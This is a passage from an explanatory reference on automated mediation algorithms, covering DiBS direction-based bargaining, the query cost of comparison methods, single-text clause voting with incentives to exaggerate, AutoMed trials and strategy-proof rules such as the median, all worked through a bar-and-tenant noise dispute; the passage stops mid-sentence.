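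Write xₖ for the draft after k steps, xᵢ* for party i's ideal outcome, and vᵢ(xₖ) for party i's preferred direction at that draft, as an arrow of length one. With N parties, the next draft is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ × ( ‖xₖ − x₁*‖ · v₁(xₖ) + … + ‖xₖ − x_N*‖ · v_N(xₖ) )

Here ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ is the straight-line distance from the draft to party i's ideal outcome, and αₖ is a small positive number that sets the step size. If the current draft is a party's ideal outcome, that party's arrow has length zero.

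DiBS weights each party's arrow by the draft's distance from that party's ideal, because equal arrows can cancel out too early. Suppose closing time is the only issue, the tenant's ideal is 8 pm, the owner's is midnight, and the draft says 11 pm. If the mediator simply added the two arrows, they would cancel and the draft would stay at 11 pm. Under DiBS, the tenant's arrow has a weight of 0.75 and the owner's has a weight of 0.25, because the draft is three times as far from the tenant's ideal. With αₖ fixed at 0.1, the next drafts are 10:48, 10:38 and 10:31 pm, and they continue towards 10 pm.

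On a single issue, each weighted arrow is the gap between the draft and that party's ideal, so the arrows balance at the average of the ideals, wherever the draft starts. With two issues and the costs used above, the arrows balance only at (0.8, 0.2). DiBS reaches that point both from the midpoint and from a starting draft of 8.48 pm with one night of music.

A step-by-step search for the Nash solution also uses weights, giving more to a party that has gained little compared with its outside option. Measuring that gain requires knowing the party's utility. DiBS instead measures how far the draft is from what each party asked for, which anyone who can read the terms can check.

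The drawback is that some steps make a party worse off. If the draft starts with an 8.48 pm closing time and one night of music, the first step under DiBS makes the closing time later and keeps the music the same, a change the tenant dislikes. By the end, the tenant's cost has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. A tenant who could reject individual steps would reject that first one, so the mediator has to treat the intermediate drafts as part of its calculation and ask for acceptance only at the end.

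### What the method guarantees

When the draft stops moving, the weighted arrows add up to zero. Gupta and colleagues use this to prove that the final draft is *Pareto-stationary*, meaning that the gradients of the parties' costs sum to zero when multiplied by some set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. No direction of change then reduces every party's cost at a rate above zero. If the costs are also strictly convex (curving upwards everywhere, like a bowl), the draft is Pareto-efficient.

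DiBS is symmetric because the order of the parties in the sum doesn't matter. Changing a party's utilities also has no effect if the order of the outcomes stays the same, because the party's ideal outcome and direction answers don't change. For example, DiBS still chooses 10 pm if the tenant reports a disutility of x⁴ instead of x².

Gupta and colleagues also prove that DiBS meets Nash's requirement about removing options that nobody chose, if there is only one draft at which it can stop. But they assume that all the efficient deals lie inside the permitted range, away from its edges, so the proof doesn't cover a new restriction that removes somebody's ideal outcome. If the city bans closing after 11 pm, for example, the owner's best permitted outcome becomes 11 pm, and DiBS moves the deal from 10 pm to 9.30 pm. The mediator can avoid this change by still using midnight as the owner's ideal,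 but then it measures distance to an outcome that the owner can't have.

The formula doesn't include the outside option. DiBS is therefore not individually rational, meaning it can recommend a deal that is worse for one party than going to court. That party can refuse to sign, in which case the mediator has to use another method to find a different deal.

### Two simulations

Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS in two simulations. In one, ten agents in two groups jointly chose where each of them would stand on a square. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and further from the other. DiBS received the agents' exact preferred directions, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky methods received their full cost functions. All three methods produced reasonable arrangements. DiBS put slightly more emphasis on being near the centre, and the other two on keeping each group together.

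When the researchers squared one group's costs, the two standard solutions became skewed, but DiBS still gave a balanced result, as it had to. DiBS also converged, which is more informative because the costs in this simulation were not convex, so convergence wasn't guaranteed.

The other simulation is closer to what a mediator would face, because the program had to estimate the directions from comparison queries. Ten simulated investors shared a fund, which the program had to divide among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks. Each investor weighed risk against expected return using real share prices from a different period, and the periods ranged from five days to eight years. The researchers created 100 cases for each number of stocks. The program could ask each investor 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparison queries per step, for up to 1,000 steps.

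Gupta and colleagues measured error by comparing the final portfolio with the one that DiBS reached using exact directions. They divided the distance between the two by the distance from the starting portfolio to the exact result. An error of 0 means that the portfolios match, and an error of 1 means that the final portfolio is as far from the exact result as the starting one was. The error fell with more queries and grew with more stocks. The median error stayed below 1 even with fewer queries per step than stocks, but this means only that the typical final portfolio was closer to the exact result than the starting portfolio was.

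A formula can answer these questions instantly, but a person can't. Even with one comparison per step, each investor has to answer 1,000 questions if the program uses all its steps, which takes about 83 minutes at five seconds a question. With 10,000 comparisons per step, each investor has to answer ten million questions, which takes more than a year and a half of answering day and night.

### How many questions a direction takes

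Choosing the questions better can reduce these numbers. The tenant will prefer a very small change to the draft if it points within 90 degrees of the tenant's preferred direction, so each answer rules out half of the possible directions. With two terms, the possible directions form a circle, and eight well-chosen questions narrow it to an arc of 360/2⁸ degrees, or about 1.4 degrees.

When there are more terms, the mediator can look for trade-offs that leave a party indifferent. For example, the tenant might accept closing 20 minutes later in return for slightly less music, and be no better or worse off. With d terms there are d − 1 independent trade-offs of this kind, and the preferred direction is perpendicular to all of them. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, use this idea to estimate a direction to within an error of ε with a number of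 comparisons proportional to

d × log(d/ε)

They also prove that every method needs at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) questions, so there is little room for improvement. For 50 stocks and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives about 450 questions per step, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor. Over 1,000 steps, that is 450,000 questions per investor. The mediator would also have to take far fewer steps for the method to be practical for people.

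DiBS also needs each party's ideal outcome. Gupta and colleagues note that if a party can't name its ideal, the mediator can search for it with comparisons. In the worst case, the number of direction estimates in Scheinberg and Xiong's search grows with the square of the precision, so halving the permitted error can quadruple the work. A party that can state its ideal outcome saves the mediator most of this work.

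These counts assume that every answer is correct. If people sometimes answer wrongly, the mediator can repeat a question and use the majority answer. Scheinberg and Xiong explain that the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of a person's advantage over guessing, so someone who is right 55% of the time needs about four times as many repeats as someone who is right 60% of the time. Repetition works only if the mistakes are independent, but a person who hears the same question twice will probably give the same answer. Small changes are the most informative for the mathematics, but they make this problem worse because few tenants have a firm opinion about closing two minutes earlier.

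Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, tried a related method on people. Their program is one of the parties and not a mediator. It offers trades to a partner whose preferences it doesn't know, and learns only whether the partner accepts. Each refusal rules out about half of the directions that the partner might prefer. The program encloses the remaining directions in a cone, and narrows the cone after every batch of refusals. If θ is the angle between the centre of the cone and its edge, and there are n kinds of goods, then after each batch

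sin(new θ) = sin(θ) × √(1 − 1/(2n))

With three kinds of goods, the program starts with three offers and then makes them in batches of two. By this reference's calculation, 19 refusals in a row narrow the cone from 90 degrees to about 29. If the partner keeps refusing after many more offers, the program can conclude that almost no trade would help both sides, or that the partner already has nearly everything it wants.

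In the user study, 145 people recruited online traded three kinds of fruit with a program for up to ten minutes. Each person first chose a target amount of each fruit and earned a bonus for getting close to it. The cone method made about 28 offers per session, and people accepted about ten of them. A method that started from the offers best for the program made about 18, and people accepted about four. These counts give some idea of how many questions people will answer in ten minutes. With two terms, each direction takes about nine comparisons, so 28 questions would be enough for roughly three directions.

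The participants also accepted many trades that moved them away from the targets they had chosen. With the cone method, these made up about a third of accepted trades when the person's and the program's goals conflicted little or only partly, and two-thirds when both sides wanted the same fruit, though the latter figure comes from only nine sessions. Murthy and colleagues suggest that people may have answered irrationally, or that the scoring formula didn't match their real preferences. In either case, a mediator that treats each acceptance as proof of a preference will sometimes get the direction wrong.

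### A gap in the convergence proof

A mediator who uses DiBS also needs the draft to settle eventually. Gupta and colleagues state that it will, from any starting point, if the costs are smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards at no less than some minimum rate). The step sizes must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with αₖ = 1/k. The theorem doesn't limit the number of steps. If the method can stop at several drafts, the theorem also doesn't specify which one the parties will reach, so the starting draft could still matter.

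The printed proof follows the combined pull on the draft and tries to show that its length always shrinks. Let hᵢ(x) be party i's weighted arrow with the sign reversed, and let J be the matrix of its derivatives. The argument requires

uᵀJu > 0

for every vector u other than zero. Gupta and colleagues check this for vectors that are parallel to the gradient of the party's cost and for vectors that are perpendicular to it. Any other vector is a mixture of the two, and multiplying out a mixture produces cross terms that their check leaves out. These terms can be negative and large enough to reverse the result.

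This happens for a party with the cost x² + 30y² at the point (1, 1). The figures are this reference's own calculation. The matrix J is approximately

| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| First component of h | 0.071 | −0.024 |
| Second component of h | 0.705 | 0.708 |

For u = (2, −1), this gives

uᵀJu ≈ 4 × 0.071 − 2 × (0.705 − 0.024) + 0.708 ≈ −0.37

The cost is smooth and strongly convex, so it meets the theorem's conditions, but the inequality is false. This is a gap in the proof, not an example of DiBS failing to converge. If this party were the only one, the draft would still move towards the party's ideal outcome, because every sufficiently small step reduces the cost. The theorem may well be true but need a different argument. Gupta and colleagues' project page doesn't mention a correction.

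### How the units change the deal

With two parties, DiBS can stop only where the two weighted arrows cancel out, so they must point in opposite directions and have the same length. If the costs are strictly convex, opposite directions mean that the deal is efficient. Equal lengths mean that the deal is equally far from the ideal outcome each party asked for.

In the example with closing time and music, DiBS chooses (0.8, 0.2), which is efficient and equally far from (0, 0) and (1, 1). These distances depend on the units, so the choice may be less fair than it sounds. Here x = 1 represents four hours and y = 1 represents five nights, so the mediator treats a four-hour change in closing time as equal to a change of five music nights, although neither party agreed to that.

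Now suppose the mediator measures closing time in units ten times finer, of 24 minutes each, and leaves the music scale alone. The parties' preferences and the set of efficient deals are the same as before. But differences in closing time now count ten times as much towards distance, so a deal can be equally far from both ideals only if the bar closes at about 10 pm. This reference's calculation gives the following results, with both deals written in the original units:

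| Unit for closing time | Deal (x, y) | Tenant's cost | Owner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 24 minutes | (0.50, 0.06) | 0.27 | 1.87 |

Under the new deal, the bar closes at about 10 pm and can have music roughly once every three weeks. The tenant's loss has fallen by two-thirds and the owner's has more than doubled. If going to court would mean a loss of 1 for each of them, both would sign the first deal, but the owner would refuse the second.

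The units also affect honest answers to direction queries. A party's preferred direction is the one that helps it most for a given distance, so that direction changes when the mediator measures distance differently. Answers to comparison queries about complete drafts don't depend on the units, but the mediator still has to choose units to turn those answers into a direction.

One remedy would be to divide each term by the gap between the two parties' ideals on that term, so that the result is the same whether the parties count in hours or minutes. But this would give each party's stated ideal even more influence, since the ideals would set the scale as well as the distances.

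### Claiming a false ideal

Gupta and colleagues say that DiBS is robust to exaggeration. This is true when a party exaggerates how strongly it prefers something, but a party can still lie about what it wants most. Suppose again that closing time is the only issue, and that the tenant's true ideal is x = 0.3, or 9.12 pm, while the owner's is still midnight. If both are honest, DiBS chooses the average, 0.65, or 10.36 pm.

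If the tenant claims that its ideal is 8 pm, the average falls to 0.5 and the bar closes at 10 pm. If each party's cost is the squared distance between the closing time and its true ideal, then by this report's calculation the lie lowers the tenant's cost from about 0.12 to 0.04 and raises the owner's from about 0.12 to 0.25.

The tenant doesn't have to lie about any direction. Suppose the mediator starts from the owner's proposal of midnight and moves the draft in small steps. Every draft it asks about is later than 9.12 pm, and the tenant really does want to close earlier than each of them. Checking the direction answers against the tenant's true preferences would therefore find nothing wrong. If the mediator asks about earlier closing times to verify the ideal, the tenant has to lie, for example by saying that it prefers 8 pm to 9 pm. The mediator can catch these lies only if it has other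 evidence of what the tenant wants.

With two parties, the result moves by half a minute for every minute that one of them shifts its stated ideal, so limits on what they can ask for matter. If the mediator accepted any closing time as an ideal, the tenant could claim 6.24 pm and get exactly 9.12 pm, as long as the owner stayed honest. The owner has the same incentive to claim a time well after midnight. On a single issue, a mediator can remove this incentive by using a median instead of an average.

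## Putting one draft to repeated yes-or-no votes

Averages and medians work for terms that lie on a scale, such as a closing time. Many contract clauses have no scale, such as whether the bar soundproofs its ceiling. Clauses can also affect each other's value. For example, the tenant upstairs will mind live music less if the ceiling is soundproof. A mediator can still work from one draft, changing one clause at a time and asking both parties whether they accept each change.

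Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, created the single negotiating text and described it with William Ury in *Getting to Yes*. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* traces the method from Fisher's writings to its best-known use, at Camp David in September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin.

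The American team worked from a text that Carter controlled. According to The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, an excerpt from a book by Lawrence Wright, this let Carter preserve what had been agreed and gradually reduce the points in dispute. American experts stayed in touch with both delegations and drafted wording to bridge their differences, according to a State Department record, the Office of the Historian's *26. Editorial Note*. Sometimes moving a clause was enough. When Begin objected to UN Resolution 242, Carter moved it from the main text to an appendix, where it was still formally part of the agreement.

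But Carter did much more than collect reactions. When he presented the first American draft, on the sixth day, he warned that Begin would take the blame if the talks failed. On the eleventh day Sadat ordered a helicopter so he could leave, and Carter threatened to break off relations with Egypt. Camp David's success is therefore weak evidence that a single text works on its own.

### Voting on a hundred clauses

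Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, turned the single text into an algorithm and tested it on simulated parties. Their contract has 100 possible clauses, and Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it isn't. This allows 2¹⁰⁰ different contracts, or about 10³⁰. A party's utility is

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is what the party gains or loses from having clauses i and j in the contract together, and Hᵢᵢ is the value of clause i by itself. Each party has its own table of these numbers, which the researchers drew at random between −1 and 1 for every run.

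The mediator starts with a random contract, adds or removes one clause at random, and asks each party to accept or reject the result. If both accept, the new draft replaces the old one. Otherwise the mediator returns to the last draft that both accepted and tries another change. Each vote answers a comparison query, in which the party decides between two drafts, so the mediator never sees numerical utilities.

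If the parties accepted only improvements, this procedure reached 98% of the highest possible total utility when the clauses were independent, but only 87% when they were linked. The bar dispute shows how parties can get stuck. Suppose the mediator's current draft includes neither soundproofing nor live music, and that the parties' gains compared with that draft are as follows:

| Draft | Tenant | Owner |
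|---|---|---|
| Neither clause | 0 | 0 |
| Soundproofing only | 2 | −3 |
| Live music only | −4 | 5 |
| Both clauses | 1 | 2 |

Both parties would prefer a contract with both the soundproofing and music clauses. But the owner rejects soundproofing by itself and the tenant rejects music by itself, so a mediator that changes one clause at a time never reaches that contract.

Klein and colleagues borrowed a remedy from simulated annealing, a search method that takes some backward steps early on to avoid settling for a poor solution. They compared two kinds of voter. A *stubborn* voter, which they call a hill-climber, accepts a draft only if it is better than the last one both sides accepted. A *flexible* voter, or annealer, also accepts some losses, with probability

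min(1, e^(−loss/T))

The number T, called the temperature, starts high and gradually falls, so a voter who starts out flexible ends up stubborn. The formula in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* has "max" where it should have "min", which would make the voter accept everything. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), a second article from the same year, gives the correct formula.

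If both parties in the bar dispute are flexible and T is 6, the owner has about a 61% chance of accepting soundproofing, which is a loss of 3 for the owner. If the mediator then proposes adding music, a loss of 1 for the tenant, the tenant has about an 85% chance of accepting. Once T has fallen to 1, these chances are only 5% and 37%.

### Why stubbornness pays

Now suppose the owner is flexible and the tenant is stubborn. The owner agrees to soundproofing but the tenant refuses the music, so the draft still leaves the tenant with a gain of 2 and the owner with a loss of 3. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. The table gives each party's utility from the final contract as a share of the most it could get from any contract, with party 1 first.

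| | Party 2 stubborn | Party 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 stubborn | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.51 |
| Party 1 flexible | 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.84 |

If party 2 is stubborn, party 1 gets 0.73 by being stubborn too and 0.51 by being flexible. If party 2 is flexible, party 1 gets 0.99 by being stubborn and 0.84 by being flexible. Party 1 does better by being stubborn either way, and so does party 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma: two self-interested parties will both be stubborn and get about 0.73 each, although they would each get 0.84 if both were flexible.

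A party could try to protect itself by starting out flexible and turning stubborn if the other side is stubborn. Flexible voters accept many more proposals, so a party can eventually recognise them, but in the simulations this took several hundred proposals. The first 100 had already settled 40 to 60% of the final total utility, so the party could not fully recover. Against a stubborn opponent, this strategy scored 340 points, compared with 180 for staying flexible and 400 for being stubborn from the start. When Klein and colleagues gave the flexible party a lower starting temperature, it no longer lost out to a stubborn opponent, but the total was only slightly better than with two stubborn parties.

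### Making the mediator flexible instead

Klein and colleagues solved this by making the mediator flexible, so that the parties could stay stubborn. The mediator sometimes bases its next proposal on a draft that a party has rejected, though it does this less often as time goes on. In the bar dispute, it could keep the draft with only soundproofing after the owner votes against it, and then propose adding the music. The owner never has to volunteer a concession that the tenant could exploit.

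With plain accept-or-reject votes, total utility was still significantly lower than with two flexible parties, so the researchers had each party mark its vote as strong or weak. The mediator gives a strong accept 1 point, a weak accept 0, a weak reject −1 and a strong reject −2, and adds the two parties' points. It adopts any draft that scores zero or more, and sometimes one with a negative score. A strong accept from one party therefore overrides a weak reject from the other, which lets the mediator make a change that helps one party a lot and hurts the other a little. Total utility rose to about 99% of the maximum. Adding more grades of strength brought no further improvement.

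A strong or weak mark is a very rough cardinal utility, because it indicates the size of a gain or loss. Adding up marks from two parties also requires assuming that "strong" means about the same for both. Klein and colleagues arranged this by programming each party to mark roughly half of its accepts and half of its rejects as strong, but a real party could mark as many as it liked.

### How exaggeration comes back

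If one party marks every vote as strong and the other is honest, the exaggerator gets 0.93 of its best possible utility and the honest party gets 0.66. In the bar dispute, suppose the draft has soundproofing and the mediator proposes adding music. The owner votes a strong accept. If the tenant honestly votes a weak reject, the score is 0 and the music goes into the draft. If the tenant exaggerates and votes a strong reject, the score is −1, and the tenant will probably keep the soundproofing without the music.

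When both parties exaggerate, each gets 0.81, compared with 0.84 if both are honest. But a party whose opponent exaggerates does better by exaggerating too, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. With one extra bit of information per vote, the mediator got most of what it could have gained from numerical utilities, but the parties had a reason to misreport that bit.

Limiting the number of strong votes didn't help. With a low limit, the mediator lost information it needed, and with a high one, an exaggerator could save its strong votes for the end and use them to move the contract toward its own preferences. Klein and colleagues looked instead at contested wins, where the mediator adopts a draft that one party supports and the other rejects. Requiring both parties to have the same number of contested wins over the whole negotiation wasn't enough either. A running limit did work, with neither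 party ever allowed to be more than three contested wins ahead.

| | Both honest | One exaggerates (exaggerator / honest party) | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Lead of at most three | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

With the limit, a party does better by being honest whatever the other side does. Klein and colleagues compare contested wins to tokens that both sides must spend at about the same rate. An honest party spends nearly all of its tokens on changes that matter a lot to it, while an exaggerator wastes many on small gains. When both parties are honest, the limit lowers total utility only from 99% to 98% of the maximum.

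These results come from simulations. Honest parties did better against opponents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end, but nobody had proved that every other kind of lie would fail. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein and colleagues list such a proof as future work and expect it to need new techniques. The lies they describe all overstate the strength of a vote, but a real party could also reject a draft it likes. Some simpler problems have rules that provably make honesty the best choice.

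### Time and trust

Each run of the simulation used 2,500 proposals, partly because the mediator chose its changes at random and many of them were hopeless. At 30 seconds per vote, a person would need almost 21 hours to vote on them all. The mediator is also allowed to ignore votes, so the parties must trust it not to ignore one side's more often than the other's. The limit on contested wins reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

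Klein and colleagues therefore designed a version without a mediator. The parties take turns proposing a change to one clause, and both mark how strongly they feel about it. If the combined score is negative, they roll dice that both can see to decide whether to accept the change anyway, and the odds of acceptance fall as the negotiation goes on. Each party starts with two tokens and has to hand one over whenever it overrides the other's rejection. This version also reached 99% of the maximum total, in about 200 exchanges. At 30 seconds each, the exchanges would take about 100 minutes, which is feasible for a serious dispute.

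In both versions, a party compares each draft with the current one rather than with its outside option. Real parties would still need a final vote on whether to sign.

The original procedure has also proved useful in simulations of Wi-Fi channel assignment. In *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization*, Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues (2019) simulated two internet providers assigning one of 11 channels to each of their access points, which can interfere with others nearby. In the most complex cases, flexible voting found better assignments than a central optimiser in about a tenth of the time. But the researchers decided how the providers would vote, so this doesn't show that a self-interested provider would choose to be flexible.

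### Splitting a contract into clusters

Klein and colleagues suggested that the parties could also save time by telling the mediator which clauses depend heavily on each other. Robu and Klein use this information to break a contract into parts. Their mediator draws a network in which each clause is a point, and a line joins two clauses if one affects the value of the other to either party. Software then looks for a few connecting clauses whose removal would split the network into separate clusters. Once the mediator fixes the connecting clauses, the choices in one cluster no longer affect the value of those in another, so it can search each cluster separately. It repeats this search for every possible setting of the connecting clauses.

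Suppose the bar contract has eight yes-or-no clauses. Four are about noise indoors, three are about customers on the pavement, and one, whether the bar opens a back terrace, affects both groups. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible contracts. With the terrace clause fixed, the mediator has to consider only 2⁴ = 16 indoor packages and 2³ = 8 pavement packages. The terrace clause has two settings, so the total is

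2 × (16 + 8) = 48

The reduction grows quickly with the size of the contract. With ten clauses in each group and one connecting clause, the count falls from 2,097,152 to 4,096. With 100 clauses in five groups of 20 and six connecting clauses, it falls from about 10³⁰ to about 335 million, which is manageable for a computer but not for a person.

A mediator that uses comparison queries has more to do. For each setting of the terrace clause, it asks both parties to rank the 16 indoor packages and the 8 pavement packages, then keeps only the Pareto-efficient packages in each group. A standard sorting method needs up to 49 comparisons to rank 16 packages and 17 to rank 8, so each party answers up to 66 questions per setting, or 132 across both settings.

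The mediator then has to combine the packages, and two efficient packages don't always make an efficient contract. Suppose the first indoor package is worth 3 to the tenant and 0 to the owner, and the second is worth 0 to the tenant and 1 to the owner. The first pavement package is worth 0 to the tenant and 3 to the owner, and the second is worth 1 to the tenant and 0 to the owner. No package is better than its alternative for both parties. But the two first packages together give each party 3, while the two second packages together give each party only 1. The mediator doesn't know these values and can't add them up, so it needs more comparisons to find out that one combination is better for both parties.

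How much splitting helps depends on how the clauses are linked. Robu and Klein simulated contracts with 50 clauses and 50 links, using value queries:

| Pattern of links | Connecting clauses | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| A few clauses have most of the links | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Links mostly join neighbouring clauses | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Links are random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

They argue that the first pattern is common in real networks and therefore likely in practical negotiations, but they didn't test the method on actual contracts. If nearly every clause affects every other, splitting the contract saves almost no work. The random contracts in the 2003 voting simulations were like this, since any pair of clauses could interact. The voting procedure can handle such contracts without knowing which clauses are linked, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient result. Robu and Klein's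 method guarantees one if the mediator has the right map of the links and the parties can answer all its questions.

### An early test with people

Chalamish and Kraus (2007) tested AutoMed, an automated mediator, on people who negotiated directly with each other. AutoMed watches the offers they exchange and occasionally proposes a complete deal, which either party can reject. In the version that Chalamish and Kraus (2010) describe, each party ranks the issues by importance and then ranks the possible outcomes on each issue. The program turns these rankings into scores by assuming equal steps between outcomes. If an issue has three outcomes, for example, they score 0, ½ and 1, and the program multiplies each score by the importance of the issue. The program thus guesses how much each outcome is worth to each party without asking them to state it.

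People found rankings easier to give than numbers. In a simulated job negotiation with 24 pairs, one person in each pair ranked the issues and outcomes while the other assigned numbers to them. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, while assigning numbers took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The people who gave rankings also rated their answers as more accurate.

In the main experiment, 82 students worked in pairs, playing Britain and Zimbabwe as they negotiated a tobacco treaty with 432 possible deals. All 21 pairs with AutoMed reached a full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 pairs without it, and the AutoMed pairs finished faster. Seven pairs accepted a deal that AutoMed had proposed. However, the researchers assigned the students their preferences and loaded them into the program, so AutoMed didn't have to elicit them.

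A later experiment found that AutoMed did not improve the deals themselves. Lin, Gev and Kraus (2011), in *Facilitating Better Negotiation Solutions using AniMed*, had 52 pairs settle a dispute between neighbours about noise, rubbish and shared spaces. The two sides' combined score averaged 1,241 with AutoMed and 1,240 with no mediator. AniMed, a new mediator that also knew only rankings but could suggest trades covering only some of the issues, raised it to 1,388. There were only 13 pairs in each group, but the difference was statistically significant. Participants in every group were about equally satisfied with their deals, so a mediator can't tell from the parties' satisfaction whether they have missed a better deal.

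AutoMed also favours a party that refuses to compromise when the other is willing to, as Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge, because it looks for a deal between the two sides' latest offers. If the owner keeps making concessions while the tenant repeats the same demand, AutoMed's proposals will move towards that demand.

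## Rules that make honest answers the best answers

A party can gain by exaggerating how strongly it feels about the drafts it votes on, or by lying about its ideal outcome. For some disputes, a mediator can prevent this by using a *strategy-proof* rule, under which no party can gain by answering untruthfully, whatever the other party wants or says.

Fallback bargaining isn't strategy-proof. In the bar dispute, the tenant ranks the five deals A, B, D, C, E and the owner ranks them E, D, B, C, A, so B and D tie in round three. If the tenant moves C above D, B becomes the only overlap, and the tenant prefers B to D. If the owner also lies, by moving C above B, the only overlap is C, which both of them like less than B or D.

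### Two theorems about lying

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that strategy-proof rules, under which lying never pays, are rare. Their theorem covers rules that pick one outcome from the parties' rankings without using chance, when at least three outcomes can win and a party might hold any ranking. Any such rule that is strategy-proof must always give the same party its favourite. A mediator can't use a rule like that, because the other party would refuse the outcome whenever it preferred court.

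The theorem holds only when all of these assumptions do. With only two outcomes, signing a draft or going to court, the mediator can use the rule "sign only if both prefer it", and neither party gains by voting against its own preference. Tossing a coin to decide whose favourite wins also gives neither party a reason to lie, though the loser may still walk out. For a mediator, the most useful assumption to drop is that a party might hold any ranking.

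The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, from 1983, is about a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each knows only what the item is worth to itself. The two values are independent and come from overlapping ranges, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense, and both parties care only about their expected gain. No rule can then do all of the following:

- make them trade exactly when the buyer values the item more
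- leave neither of them expecting to lose by taking part
- work without a subsidy from outside
- make honesty the best policy

The theorem holds even if honesty only has to be best on average against an honest opponent, which is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness.

Splitting a fixed sum raises the same difficulty. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes a standard rule in which two people with private outside options each request a share of 100 points. If the requests add up to more than 100, there is no deal. Otherwise, each person gets their request plus half of what is left over. In the best-known equilibrium, a person whose outside option is below 75 requests 25 points plus two-thirds of that option. People with outside options of 30 and 50 therefore request 45 and about 58, and the deal fails even though it would have gained them 20 points in total.

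This happens whenever the outside options add up to between 75 and 100. If every outside option from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that covers 22% of all pairs, according to Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023), in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*. Only half of all pairs can gain from a deal, so the rule loses about 44% of the possible agreements. People also behave strategically in laboratory experiments. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested a sealed-bid rule for internet disputes and found that it encouraged aggressive bids.

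### Taking the median

If closing time is the only issue, most people have *single-peaked* preferences. They have one ideal time and like other times less the further those times are from it in either direction. This excludes someone who would be happy with 8 pm or midnight but hates 10 pm. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, a simple rule is strategy-proof.

Suppose the tenant's ideal is x = 0.3, or 9.12 pm, and the owner's is 1, or midnight. Before asking for their ideals, the mediator sets a default of 0.5, or 10 pm. It then takes the median of the three numbers, which is 0.5. The median stays at 0.5 if the tenant claims any ideal at or before 10 pm. If the tenant claims a later one, such as 0.7, the result moves to 0.7, which the tenant likes less. The owner can't gain by lying either, since only a claim earlier than 10 pm would change the result, and the bar would then close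 earlier. With an average, by contrast, the tenant gained by pretending to want 8 pm.

If both ideals are on the same side of the default, the result is the ideal nearer to it. The result therefore never falls outside the range between the two ideals, which makes it efficient. But in a typical dispute the ideals lie on opposite sides and the result is the default, so whoever sets the default also sets the closing time.

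The rule has a more serious problem in mediation. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2025) develops a theory for disputes in which everyone knows what each side wants, but not when it would rather go to court. Their earlier draft, *Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mediation* (2018), contrasts these disputes with voting, where the voters' ideals are private and nobody has an outside option.

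Suppose the owner would rather sue than close before 10.30 pm. The median rule proposes 10 pm and the owner refuses, even if the tenant would have accepted 10.45. The mediator could ask both sides for their limits and move the proposal just far enough to respect them. But then an owner who would accept 9 pm can claim a limit of 10.30 and gain half an hour.

### Why one issue isn't enough

Kesten and Özyurt prove that no cleverer rule solves this problem when there is only one issue. Suppose the bar can close at 9 pm, which the tenant prefers, or at 11 pm, which the owner prefers. Each party accepts its own favourite, and only that party knows whether it would also accept the other time. An efficient and individually rational rule has to fill in three of the four cases like this:

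| | Owner accepts both times | Owner accepts only 11 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant accepts only 9 pm | 9 pm | Court |
| Tenant accepts both times | ? | 11 pm |

In the remaining case, both parties would accept either time. If the rule chooses 9 pm, the owner can move closing time to 11 by claiming to accept only 11 pm. If the rule chooses 11 pm, the tenant can move it to 9 the same way. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because either party could still guarantee its favourite time by claiming to accept only that one.

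The lie is risky, however, because if the other party also accepts only its own favourite, both end up in court. Kesten and Özyurt note that if the parties are risk-averse enough, some efficient rules make honesty the best choice on average.

The problem remains even when there are more options or the parties' rankings partly agree. Once the mediator deletes every inefficient deal, two parties with different favourites rank the remaining deals in opposite orders. In the list of five deals above, after C is deleted, the tenant ranks the rest A, B, D, E and the owner ranks them E, D, B, A.

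### Adding something to trade

Kesten and Özyurt solve this by adding a second issue on which both parties prefer every possible outcome to no agreement. Suppose the city offers the tenant and the owner a €6,000 noise grant if they settle. The mediator pairs each closing time with a split of the grant, so that the more a party likes the closing time, the smaller its share.

| Package | Closing time | Tenant's share | Owner's share |
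|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 pm | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| 2 | 9.30 pm | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| 3 | 10 pm | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| 4 | 10.30 pm | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| 5 | 11 pm | €5,000 | €1,000 |

In Kesten and Özyurt's notation, x₁ to x₅ are the closing times and y₁ to y₅ are the ways of sharing the grant, both numbered from the tenant's favourite to the owner's. Package 2 is therefore (x₂, y₄).

A rule they call *constrained shortlisting* works as follows:

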